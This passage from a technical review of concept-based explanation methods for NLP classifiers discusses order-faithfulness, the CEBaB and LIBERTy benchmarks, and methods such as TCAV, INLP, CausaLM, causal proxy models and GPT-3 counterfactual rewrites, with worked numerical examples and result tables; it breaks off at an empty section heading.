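Many explanation methods don't estimate a change in probability at all. They give each concept an importance score on a scale of their own, and a distance from the measured effect then depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. If $S(C_1)$ and $S(C_2)$ are a method's scores for two concept changes, the method is order-faithful when

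$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}(C_2).$$

The expectation is over datasets drawn from the same data-generating process. Gat and colleagues give the example of a hiring model, where an auditor needs to know whether gender matters more than experience. An explanation that ranks the two in the wrong order fails, whatever units it uses. They consider correct ranking necessary for a faithful explanation but don't claim it is sufficient. A method could rank every concept correctly and still overestimate all the effects tenfold.

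The formula compares signed effects, although the accompanying argument is about importance. A change that lowers the output by 0.5 therefore ranks below one that raises it by 0.1, even though the first change matters more. Ranking by importance requires taking absolute values first.

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues turned this pass-or-fail criterion into a score for individual texts. For each text, they take two concept changes and subtract one measured effect from the other, then do the same with the estimated effects. The score is the share of entries in which the two differences have the same sign, and they average it over texts and pairs of changes.

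To apply this to the example, suppose that a second edit of the same review improves the ambiance instead of the service, and that the model's output for it is (0.10, 0.50, 0.40). The measured effect of ambiance is then (−0.10, 0.00, +0.10). The estimates for ambiance are invented too:

| | Service | Ambiance | Service minus ambiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | (−0.15, −0.35, +0.50) | (−0.10, 0.00, +0.10) | (−0.05, −0.35, +0.40) |
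| Method A | (−0.05, −0.10, +0.15) | (−0.07, +0.02, +0.05) | (+0.02, −0.12, +0.10) |
| Method B | (+0.50, −0.15, −0.35) | (+0.20, −0.10, −0.10) | (+0.30, −0.05, −0.25) |

Method A has the right sign for "neutral" and "positive" but the wrong one for "negative", so it scores 2/3. Method B is right only for "neutral" and scores 1/3. Multiplying all of Method A's estimates by ten would leave its score at 2/3 but raise its L2 distance for service from 0.44 to 1.24, which is worse than Method B's. The score also doesn't depend on how far apart the two measured effects are. Method A's mistake on "negative", where they differ by only 0.05, lowers its score as much as a mistake on "positive" would, where they differ by 0.40.

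Toker and colleagues report no random baseline for this measure, but one can derive it. If a method's estimates are random and unrelated to the concepts, swapping its estimates for two changes reverses every sign in their difference, so each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative and matches the measured sign half the time. The random baseline is therefore 0.50 for any number of classes, if there are no ties.

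Their definition has no rule for ties. A method that always predicts no effect gives a difference of (0, 0, 0), which scores 0 if a zero never matches a plus or a minus, and 0.50 if a tie earns half a point. Exact ties are unlikely among measured effects, because the outputs are probabilities with many decimal places, but some methods produce them routinely. Several of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested do not use the concept's new value, so they give the same estimate for changing the food from positive to negative as from positive to unknown. A score below 0.50 may therefore come from ties as well as from reversed rankings.

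Toker and colleagues also compute a global version, which ranks whole concepts instead of changes to single texts. They sum the absolute values of the average effect over the output classes, then average over all changes of a concept. Taking absolute values removes the problem with signs but also discards the direction of the effects, so a method could score well while mistaking every improvement for a deterioration.

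### The theorem and its assumption

Gat and colleagues prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes. Their theorem also covers non-causal methods, which they define as any calculation from each text, the model's output for that text and the value of the concept under study. For any data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and two concept changes for which such a method gets the order wrong. For simplicity, the proof treats the model's output as a single number.

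The first half follows almost at once from a definition. Gat and colleagues call a text $\tilde x$ an approximate counterfactual only if

$$f(\tilde x) = f(x_{C=c'}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0,$$

where $x_{C=c'}$ is the true counterfactual. The output may be wrong for any one text but must be right on average. Averaging over texts then removes $\varepsilon$, the expected estimate equals the CaCE, and estimates that are right on average put the effects in the right order.

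The second half needs a construction. Suppose that good food raises a model's output by 0.5 and good service raises it by 0.3, and that a non-causal method ranks them correctly. Now add a hidden factor, say the restaurant's manager, and let the food be bad exactly when the manager is bad. Replace the model with one whose output is 0.4 higher when the food is bad and 0.4 lower when the manager is bad. In the records these two adjustments always cancel, so every text, output and label looks as it did before, and the method produces the same ranking. But an intervention on the food leaves the manager unchanged. Going from bad to good food now loses the 0.4 bonus, and the effect of food falls from 0.5 to 0.1, below that of service. The same ranking can't be right for both models. (The paper prints the two adjustments with their signs reversed, which would increase the effect of food. Exchanging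 the signs repairs the proof.)

The new model in this construction takes the manager as a direct input, whereas a real classifier receives only the text. Gat and colleagues acknowledge giving it this access to simplify the notation, and suggest that the hidden factor could instead alter the text before the model receives it.

Correlational methods can also rank concepts in the wrong order without any such device. In the invented table of 200 reviews, good service appears to raise the output by 1.7 stars but actually raises it by 0.5. If a quiet room raised the output by 1.0 star and was unrelated to the other concepts, subtracting averages would rank service above quiet, although quiet has twice the effect.

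The theorem gives a good reason to distrust methods that ignore confounders, but it doesn't show that any existing method is always order-faithful. Editing a text or retrieving a similar one doesn't by itself make the errors average to zero. For example, a retrieved review that describes better service may also describe better food, and an editor may exaggerate. The assumption that errors average to zero also concerns the model's outputs, so the same edits can satisfy it for one model and violate it for another whose outputs change with, say, exclamation marks.

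If the errors have an average of $b$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, using the mean of $K$ independent approximate counterfactuals for each text gives an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Adding counterfactuals reduces random error but not bias. Suppose that a quiet room raises a model's output by 0.5 stars, 0.2 of which come through better ambiance, and that friendly service raises it by 0.4. If the edits always hold ambiance fixed, the estimated effect of quiet is 0.3, which ranks it below service however many edits each review has. Equal biases in the two estimates would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking reverses when the biases shrink the gap between the two effects by more than its true size.

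Gat and colleagues found this problem with mediators. They told GPT-4 that a cough can affect a sore throat and asked it to rewrite a patient's message with a milder cough. One rewrite left the sore throat largely unchanged, and another made it milder. Gat and colleagues warn that a single rewrite may give a biased estimate, and they recommend using several. They add that a language model may not change the sore throat as often as a milder cough really would, and suggest that reweighting the rewrites might correct this. Averaging many rewrites without reweighting them would not remove that error.

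An evaluator can test the assumption with the CaCE-Error. If $z$ comes from an approximate counterfactual, the original text's output cancels, and $\bar y - \bar z$ is the average difference between the model's outputs on the reference texts and on the approximate ones. For a large sample, this difference should be close to zero if the assumption holds. An evaluator can't use the ICaCE-Error for this test because distances are never negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The CaCE-Error detects only biases that the reference texts don't share. If the workers and the language model that writes the approximate counterfactuals both hold ambiance fixed when they change the noise, the explained model's outputs on the two sets of texts may agree on average even though both sets miss the same part of the total effect.

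LIBERTy's references come from a known causal process, so they don't reflect an editor's habits. Explanations based on counterfactuals written by a language model had an average order-faithfulness of 0.49 on LIBERTy, about the level of chance, and 0.36 on its disease dataset. Toker and colleagues attribute these low scores to edits that follow the language model's own assumptions instead of the process that produced the texts. Errors that are equally likely to go either way can pull a score down towards 0.50 but not below it. The 0.36 therefore suggests errors with a consistent direction, unless many entries were ties counted as misses.

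## 2022: the first comparison of seven methods

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to score seven explanation methods, ranging from a lookup of similar reviews to a procedure that retrains a copy of the entire language model. They meant the lookup as a simple baseline, and most of the other methods failed to beat it.

The researchers trained four types of model to predict ratings: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network. They trained each type on three versions of the task (two, three and five classes) with five random seeds, making 60 models. Effects are specific to each trained model, so they measured them separately for each seed and averaged the errors. They also implemented T5, which writes its answers as text, but left it out because they weren't sure how to handle class labels of several tokens, such as "very positive". None of the seven methods used the edited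 versions of the training reviews to learn the effect of changing a concept.

### Methods that need only outputs and labels

Approx, short for approximate counterfactual, is the lookup. To estimate what a friendly waiter would have done for the lobster review, it needs another diner's review that is positive on food, ambiance and service and unknown on noise. It picks one such review $\tilde x$ at random, runs the model on it and subtracts:

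$$\mathrm{Approx}(x, c') = f(\tilde x) - f(x).$$

In the invented example, the model's probabilities for the lobster review were (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15). Suppose the lookup finds "Lovely room, great steak, charming server", for which the model's probabilities are (0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.30, 0.60). The estimate is the difference between the two, (−0.04, −0.08, −0.18, −0.15, +0.45), and its L2 distance from the measured effect is 0.12. A user rarely has concept labels for a new review, so a separate classifier predicts them. When Abraham and colleagues tested such classifiers, the one based on BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.87.

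ConExp, the subtraction of group averages that Goyal and colleagues had tested on images, needs only the old and new values of the concept:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(c, c') = \frac{1}{n_{c'}}\sum_{x:\,C=c'} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x:\,C=c} f(x).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of texts in which the concept has the value $c$. This calculation produced the misleading 1.7 stars in the table of 200 invented reviews.

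S-Learner comes from the statistics of treatment effects. It fits a logistic regression $E$ that predicts the explained model's output from the four concept labels alone, and then changes one label:

$$\text{S-Learner}(x, c') = E(\text{labels of } x \text{ with } C=c') - E(\text{labels of } x).$$

The idea is similar to LIME's, but with concepts in place of words. The regression includes all four concepts at once, so it can separate the effect of service from that of food. Comparing reviews within a row of the invented table also separates these effects.

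The estimate also depends on the other labels. Suppose that, in a two-class task, good food adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive", good service adds 1, bad service subtracts 1 and an unknown value adds nothing. If the food is good, improving the service from bad to good raises the log-odds from 1 to 3 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.95. If the review doesn't mention the food, the same improvement raises the log-odds from −1 to 1 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. The estimated effect is therefore 0.22 in the first review and 0.46 in the second. Any two reviews with the same four labels get the same estimate, even if their text is very different.

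### Methods that work inside the model

In a text classifier such as BERT, an encoder $\varphi$ turns the text into a vector of numbers, and a classification head $N$ turns that vector into class probabilities, so $f(x) = N(\varphi(x))$. The other four methods work on the vector or retrain the encoder.

TCAV starts by finding a direction for each concept. Abraham and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of texts that express an opinion of, say, service from those of texts labelled "unknown". The direction $v_C$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. TCAV then takes the gradient of each class score $N_k$ and measures how fast that score rises as the vector moves in this direction:

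$$\mathrm{TCAV}(C; x) = \big(\nabla N_k(\varphi(x)) \cdot v_C\big)_{k=1}^{K}.$$

The original TCAV reports the percentage of texts for which this slope is positive. A percentage over many texts can't be compared with the effect on one text, so Abraham and colleagues kept the slopes themselves. They also applied the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, because the slopes are on a different scale from probabilities.

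ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who contributed to it jointly. Let $\eta(S)$ be the class probabilities that one can recover from the text's vector by keeping only its coordinates along the directions of the concepts in the set $S$. (A small neural network translates these coordinates back into a vector that the classification head can use.) The share of concept $C$, among $m$ concepts, is

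$$\sum_{S \not\ni C} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{C\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the class probabilities when $C$ is added to the concepts in $S$. With four concepts, $C$ can be added to eight different sets. The empty set and the set of all three other concepts each have a weight of 1/4, and the other six sets each have a weight of 1/12. The original ConceptSHAP divides the model's accuracy among the concepts, but Abraham and colleagues used class probabilities instead. They also used TCAV's concept directions, although ConceptSHAP was designed to discover its own.

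INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, deletes a concept from the vector. Its inventors wanted to remove attributes such as gender from word representations. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction $w$ that the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and so on. One round multiplies the vector by

$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

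Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although new classifiers did no better than chance after four or five. The estimate is the head's output after the deletion minus its output before.

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, also removes a concept, but does so by further training a copy of the encoder. The training rewards the copy for making the concept hard to detect while keeping a chosen control concept easy to detect. For CEBaB the control was the concept most correlated with the one under study. A new classification head $N'$ then learns to predict ratings from the altered vectors $\varphi_C^{\mathrm{CF}}(x)$, and the estimate is

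$$\mathrm{CausaLM}(C; x) = N'\big(\varphi_C^{\mathrm{CF}}(x)\big) - N\big(\varphi(x)\big).$$

Feder and colleagues had averaged such differences over a dataset. Abraham and colleagues dropped the average to get an estimate for each text.

### Scores on BERT

These are the errors for BERT with five classes, where lower is better:

| Method | Uses the concept's new value | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
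|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| ConExp | yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | no | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guessing | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

S-Learner did best on L2, and Approx did best on the difference of norms. INLP and Approx were practically tied on cosine distance, since INLP's score varied by about 0.03 between seeds. The directions of TCAV's estimates were no better than random, and ConceptSHAP's were slightly worse. Abraham and colleagues called the results "starkly negative" and concluded that the field needed better explanation methods.

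The L2 errors look even worse when compared with the score of a method that always predicts no effect. TCAV's errors give a rough estimate of that score. TCAV's estimates are on average at right angles to the measured effects, and its L2 distance exceeds its difference of norms by only 0.04, which is possible only if the estimates are very short. The score for predicting no effect should therefore lie between these two errors, at roughly 0.78 to 0.82. The same reasoning gives the ranges for RoBERTa and GPT-2 below. For the LSTM, CausaLM's near-zero estimates give the score more directly.

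| L2 error, five classes | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (inferred) | 0.78–0.82 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.65–0.68 | about 0.76 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Only S-Learner beats the no-effect score on all four models, and its margins are small. By this measure, Approx, the baseline that most methods couldn't beat, is worse than predicting no effect on GPT-2 and the LSTM.

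Approx does badly on L2 and well on size for the same reason: it uses a single real review. Its estimates are about as large as real effects, but each one also contains whatever else is peculiar to the retrieved review. Suppose that the model's output equals the average for the text's four labels plus a remainder of variance $\sigma^2$, which reflects everything the labels leave out. Approx compares the edited review with an unrelated one, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. S-Learner subtracts one average from another, and its error is the difference between the remainders of the edited review and the original. If these have a correlation of $\rho$, its expected squared error is

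$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

An edit usually keeps most of the content that the labels leave out, such as a complaint about the bill, so $\rho$ should be above zero and S-Learner should perform better. This assumes that the predicted labels are right and that the regression reproduces the averages. Retrieving several reviews and averaging them, as later matching methods do, would also reduce Approx's error.

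### Other models and fewer classes

The results of INLP and CausaLM, the two methods that remove a concept, depend heavily on the type of network. INLP again has the lowest cosine distance on RoBERTa (0.58), but on GPT-2 its distance is 1.00 in all three versions of the task, the same as random guessing. CausaLM has a distance of 0.82 on GPT-2 in the five-class task but 1.00 on the LSTM. Approx and S-Learner vary less, with distances between 0.59 and 0.64 on all four models in the five-class task.

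S-Learner has the best L2 score on every model with five classes, but this lead disappears when there are fewer:

| L2 error, BERT | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| ConExp | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

TCAV's estimates are close to zero in all three columns, so its row shows roughly what a method would score by predicting no effect. With three classes, no method is clearly better than that baseline. With two classes, Approx is the best method by a wide margin, and the other three types of model show the same pattern.

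The probable reason is that most edits don't turn a negative review positive or a positive one negative, so a two-class model's output barely changes. Approx usually retrieves a review with the same sentiment and correctly estimates almost no change. When an edit does reverse the sentiment, the output changes sharply, and the retrieved review's output usually reflects that change. S-Learner's regression smooths out the sharp change, and ConExp assigns the same sizeable effect to every text.

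Yet ConExp has the best two-class cosine distance, at 0.64 on BERT against 0.75 for Approx. This distance is twice the share of wrong signs, so ConExp gets the sign wrong for 32% of the changes and Approx for about 38%. ConExp's fixed rule that better service helps is right about the sign more often than Approx's comparison of two nearly identical outputs. But many of these effects are too small to matter, so Approx's lead on L2 is more informative in practice.

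TCAV's small estimates also explain a result that Abraham and colleagues left for further analysis. They found that TCAV estimates the size of effects well with two classes but worse than random with five. (They report that it is also worse than random with three, but in their scores it is slightly ahead.) Estimates near zero are close to the right size when most effects are near zero, but too small when the effects are larger.

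### Why looking inside the model did not help

Finding a concept in a model's vector doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* therefore separates probing from causal methods, since a traditional probe tests for information in the model without intervening on it.

An encoder's vector might have just two numbers, one for food and one for noise, with a head that uses only the first. A probe could then read the noise level perfectly from the second number, even though making the room louder wouldn't change the output. If loud restaurants in the training texts also tended to have bad food, a linear classifier for noise might rely partly on the food number and find the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The gradient of the output is (1, 0), so TCAV's slope for noise would be 0.6 although noise has no effect. This can also happen when the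 head doesn't use colour and the training images link colour to shape, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars.

CEBaB offers some evidence that missing information wasn't the main problem. Abraham and colleagues used a small network to predict the rating from the text's coordinates along the four concept directions. For every model they explained, the network recovered more than 90% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Yet the explanations that ConceptSHAP and TCAV built from the same directions were useless or worse.

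A second difficulty is that Abraham and colleagues found those directions with linear classifiers that separated reviews mentioning service from reviews that don't, grouping praise with complaints. Replacing a rude waiter with a friendly one leaves the review in the same group, so the edit may not move the review's vector along TCAV's direction. And more talk about service can raise or lower a rating, depending on what the diner says.

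*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) studied TCAV and several related methods for images and found that explanations can change greatly with the dataset used to find the concepts. CEBaB's scores for TCAV and ConceptSHAP therefore apply to directions found in one set of restaurant reviews, and other texts or labels might have produced different directions.

The four methods that work inside the model do not use the concept's new value, so each gives the same estimate whether praise of the food is turned into a complaint or deleted. On average, BERT's predicted rating falls by 1.90 stars when the praise becomes a complaint and by 0.82 when it is deleted. Any single estimate must differ from at least one of these averages by 0.54 stars or more.

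For INLP and CausaLM, this follows from the fact that they remove a concept. They can represent a change to "unknown", but they can't turn a complaint into praise or add an opinion that the review lacks. Based on the counts for the whole dataset, changes to "unknown" make up about 30% of the total if the benchmark counts every edit pair in both directions.

This limitation affects the size of the estimates more than their direction. If a review praises the food, deleting the praise and replacing it with a complaint both lower the rating, so the estimated effect of deletion has roughly the right direction for replacement too. This is probably why INLP matched the best method on cosine distance without using the new value. Its difference of norms is 0.73, near the score for predicting no effect, so its estimates were probably much too small.

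CausaLM was supposed to have an advantage over INLP. Feder and colleagues had criticised INLP for revealing correlations instead of causes, because without control concepts it tends to overestimate a concept's effect. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a related problem with a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Grammatical number can then be inferred from the verb, so removing all information about number also removes the verb's identity. Similarly, if good food and good service occur together, removing all information about service also removes some information about food.

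On BERT, however, INLP has a lower error than CausaLM on both L2 (0.80 against 0.86) and cosine distance (0.59 against 0.78). Abraham and colleagues suggest that staying close to the original model matters, since INLP alters that model's vector while CausaLM trains a new model. Two separately trained classifiers can give different predictions for a review for reasons unrelated to the concept, and CausaLM counts any such difference as part of the effect. Confounding was probably also weak in this test, because most of the training texts were edits. On a benchmark with stronger correlations, CausaLM might have the lower error.

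### Was the comparison fair?

Neither TCAV nor ConceptSHAP was built to predict how much an output changes when a concept moves from one value to another. TCAV measures whether a class is generally sensitive to a concept, and ConceptSHAP measures how much each concept contributes to a model's accuracy. Abraham and colleagues changed both methods' outputs to make them comparable with the measured effects, so a poor score might reflect that change instead of the method. Approx and S-Learner also had more information than these two methods, namely the new value of the concept and predicted labels for the other three concepts.

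Abraham and colleagues list these differences and use them to explain the ranking. They regard access to the model and to labels as features on which methods naturally differ, and describe CEBaB as "a level playing field" for comparing them. They also defend individual changes to the methods. For example, they used the magnitude of TCAV's slopes instead of counting them, which TCAV's inventors had written was an option, and they gave ConceptSHAP the same concept directions as TCAV so that neither method had better ones.

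The reply is convincing for someone who wants to know how a friendly waiter would change a rating. A method that can't take "friendly waiter" as an input can't estimate that effect, and its score should reflect this. Unequal access also doesn't explain the whole ranking, because INLP beats ConExp on direction even though it has no access to the new value or to labels for the review.

The objection is stronger for ConceptSHAP. Its share describes what the concept's present value contributes to the prediction. If good food raises the probability of five stars, the share for that class is positive, but any change away from good food lowers the probability. The adapted estimate may therefore often point opposite to the effect. Reversing the sign of an estimate turns a cosine distance of $d$ into $2-d$, so ConceptSHAP's 1.20 on two-class BERT would become 0.80, equal to CausaLM's. On five-class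 BERT its 1.11 would become 0.89, still the worst result apart from TCAV's. On GPT-2 and the LSTM, its distance is close to 1.00, so reversing the sign would change almost nothing.

A wrong sign or scale cannot explain TCAV's poor results, because its cosine distance is within 0.02 of 1.00 in all twelve combinations of model and task. Goyal and colleagues had also tested TCAV in its original form, as a percentage, and it failed in that form too.

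Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes CEBaB as a benchmark for "apples-to-apples comparisons" and repeats that existing methods generally did no better than simple baselines. The description fits the reference effects and distances, which are the same for every method, but the methods receive different information. A fairer test of INLP and CausaLM would score them separately on changes to "unknown", because the published scores average these changes with changes that neither method can represent.

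### Setting a concept instead of removing it

Abraham and colleagues suggested that INLP might decisively beat their baseline if it could use the new value of the concept. Guerner and colleagues later tested a method of this kind. Their theory divides the vector $h = \varphi(x)$ into a part that carries the concept, $(I-P)h$, and a part that doesn't, $Ph$. INLP deletes the first part. Guerner and colleagues replace it with the corresponding part of another text's vector $g$, taken from texts that have the new value, and average over many such texts. Applied to a classifier, the estimate is

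$$\mathbb{E}_{g \,\mid\, C=c'}\big[N\big(Ph + (I-P)g\big)\big] - N(h).$$

For the lobster review, this replaces the part of the vector about service with the corresponding part from reviews with good service and leaves the rest unchanged. Guerner and colleagues call this a do-intervention, after Pearl's operator, because it sets the concept regardless of what usually accompanies it. Some of the resulting vectors may not match any real review.

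They took the projection $P$ either from INLP or from LEACE, a newer method that calculates it in one step instead of training a series of classifiers. These are the results with five classes, alongside the two leading methods from the original comparison:

| | BERT: L2 | Cosine | Norms | RoBERTa: L2 | Cosine | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, removing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
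| INLP, setting | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| LEACE, removing | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| LEACE, setting | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Abraham and colleagues had expected the new value to help, and on these two models, setting the concept improves every score over removing it. With INLP's projection, setting the concept also estimates the direction of effects better than any of the original seven methods. But S-Learner still has the lowest L2 error, and Approx is far better at estimating the size of effects.

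Guerner and colleagues conclude that their method occasionally beats the others on CEBaB. This conclusion depends on which methods they compare it with, and their row for the best previous results leaves out Approx. For two-class BERT, for example, the row lists a best L2 error of 0.31, but Approx had reached 0.19. Their method scores 0.37 with LEACE's projection and 0.55 with INLP's.

On GPT-2, setting the concept fails almost as completely as removing it, with cosine distances of 0.98 or 0.99 in every version of the task. One of their other experiments suggests why. Erasing restaurant concepts from the last vector of a review worked poorly in models that generate text, but it worked better when they added a prompt such as "The food was" to the end of the review and used the vector at that point. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, so its last vector may contain little information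 about the food in a simple linear form unless the next word is likely to describe it. The benchmark's standard procedure adds no such prompt.

Guerner and colleagues also measured how cleanly LEACE divides the vector in such models, using grammatical number and gender as well as the restaurant concepts. On average, deleting the concept part removed 64% of the information about the concept, and the concept part on its own preserved only 50%. They couldn't tell whether the projection had picked up correlated features or whether the models encode the concepts in a way that no linear projection can isolate. If the division is as incomplete in BERT, inserting the service part from another review replaces only some of the information about the service, and the vector still contains some information about the rude waiter in the original review.

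## 2022 to 2023: methods that train on, retrieve or write counterfactuals

All seven methods in the first comparison had to predict the effect of an edit without having learned from any edits. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Zhengxuan Wu, Karel D'Oosterlinck and three colleagues instead trained a copy of the explained model on pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Gat and colleagues had a language model write the missing counterfactual, or retrieved a similar text from a collection. Most of Wu's team and half of Gat's had also worked on CEBaB.

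Both approaches had much lower errors on CEBaB than the original seven methods. But the best versions had learned from the same kind of human edits that the benchmark uses for scoring, so part of the improvement may come from imitating the editors.

### Training a copy of the model

Wu and colleagues call the copy a causal proxy model. It starts with the explained model's weights. For an ordinary review, it should give the same output as the explained model. It should also predict what the explained model would output for an edited version of the review, without seeing the edit.

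In the input version, the proxy receives the original review followed by an extra token, an artificial word that stands for the change. Each value of each concept has its own token, which makes 12 in all, and the proxy learns what they mean during training. Let $f$ be the explained model, $q$ the proxy, $\tilde x$ an approximate counterfactual of the review $x$, and $t$ the token for the new value. The two losses are

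$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, q(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),\, q(x; t)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the invented lobster example, the explained model's probabilities for the version with the friendly waiter were (0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50). The proxy receives the review with the rude waiter and the token for good service. The cross-entropy is 1.13 if the proxy reproduces these probabilities exactly, and 1.50 if it ignores the token and repeats its output for the original review. Wu and colleagues first smooth the probabilities, which changes the values but not the principle. They give the counterfactual loss three times the weight of the mimic loss. After training, the proxy needs no counterfactual text, and the estimated effect is $q(x;t) - f(x)$.

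The hidden-state version uses no tokens. Instead, it reserves a slice of the proxy's internal state for each concept. For BERT, each slice has 192 numbers, and the four slices together fill the 768-number vector at the first position of the tenth layer. To make the waiter friendly, one runs the proxy on some other review with good service, copies the service slice from that run, and inserts it into the run on the lobster review. If $s$ is the other review and $H_C$ the slice for concept $C$, the counterfactual loss is

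$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),\; q_{H_C \leftarrow H_C(s)}(x)\big).$$

The proxy gets information about the change only from the inserted slice, so training pushes all the relevant information about service into that slice. Training also discourages the slice from carrying anything else, because the other review can have good or bad food, and information about that food would make the prediction for the lobster review worse. A third, smaller loss trains the proxy so that a small network can predict the concept's value from its slice.

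Wu and colleagues train the copy until the swap works. When they swapped slices in the original BERT without any training, the L2 error was 0.80, about the same as predicting no effect. With training, the error was 0.45. Guerner and colleagues' later method makes a similar swap in the unchanged model.

Their other checks support this account of how the proxy works. Taking the slice from a random review, regardless of that review's value for the concept, raised the error for RoBERTa from 0.47 to 0.72. Leaving out the small network's loss raised the error for BERT only from 0.45 to 0.47. Leaving out the counterfactual loss raised it to 0.79, which is unsurprising because nothing else in the training teaches the proxy to respond to a swapped slice.

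### Scores with human-written and sampled pairs

Wu and colleagues trained proxies on two kinds of pairs. The 19,684 human-written pairs come from the edited reviews in CEBaB's training set. The sampled pairs need no editors. For each review, the researchers looked for another with the same labels on three concepts and a different label on the fourth, as Approx does, which gave 74,574 pairs.

These are the errors for BERT with five classes, averaged over three training runs:

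| | Pairs used | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original seven methods | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | sampled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | sampled | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Proxy, input version | sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| S-Learner | human-written | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | human-written | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
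| Proxy, input version | human-written | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | human-written | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The top row combines the best score on each measure, so no single method achieved all three scores. With human-written pairs, both proxies reduce the L2 error from 0.74 to 0.45. Predicting no effect scores roughly 0.80, so the proxies do much better.

The proxies trained on sampled pairs are the fairer comparison with the original seven methods. Their L2 error falls to 0.63 for the input version and 0.60 for the hidden-state version. Wu and colleagues write that both proxies beat the best earlier results by a large margin in every setting. Their scores show one exception, the difference of norms on RoBERTa, where the hidden-state version with sampled pairs only ties the earlier best at 0.45.

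They chose the layer and width of the slices by comparing scores on the test set, so the results for the hidden-state version may be slightly too good. The input version needed no such choice and did about as well.

### GPT-3 as an explainer

Wu and colleagues also used GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest available language model, in a simpler way. They asked it to rewrite the review, then subtracted the explained model's output for the original from its output for the rewrite. Each prompt contained an instruction, such as to make the reviews include positive mentions of service, followed by six human-edited examples. These all had the same starting value for service and the same overall sentiment as the review to be rewritten. GPT-3 received no information about the model being explained.

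On BERT, GPT-3's rewrites did as well as the proxies. On the LSTM, they had the lowest L2 error, at 0.49 against 0.52 for the input proxy and 0.54 for the hidden-state proxy. On RoBERTa and GPT-2, they did slightly worse than the proxies. About 4,000 rewrites cost $50 (just over one cent each), whereas CEBaB's workers earned 25 cents per edit.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the human edits in the prompt with four sampled pairs, the error on BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.71, and the error on GPT-2 and the LSTM rose to about the level of predicting no effect. A sampled pair shows two unrelated reviews as if one were an edit of the other. In one prompt, the example for adding good service to "food was decent but not great" was "Lovely evening - good service and wonderful food. Perfect for fresh fish fans". GPT-3 followed this pattern when given a review by a diner who had looked forward to a celebrity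 chef's restaurant and was disappointed by average food. It left out the diner's excitement and disappointment and wrote "The service was amazing and the food was alright."

Given human edits as examples, GPT-3 changed the sentence about service and kept the rest of the review the same. The examples mainly demonstrated what counts as an edit. GPT-3 needed no information about how service affects ratings, because that effect comes from the explained model's output on the edited review.

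Some of the human examples were flawed. One original praises the meal and adds "However, the server was not nice." The edit that should make the opinion of the service positive just deletes this sentence, which removes the complaint but adds no praise for the service.

### Why S-Learner gained so little

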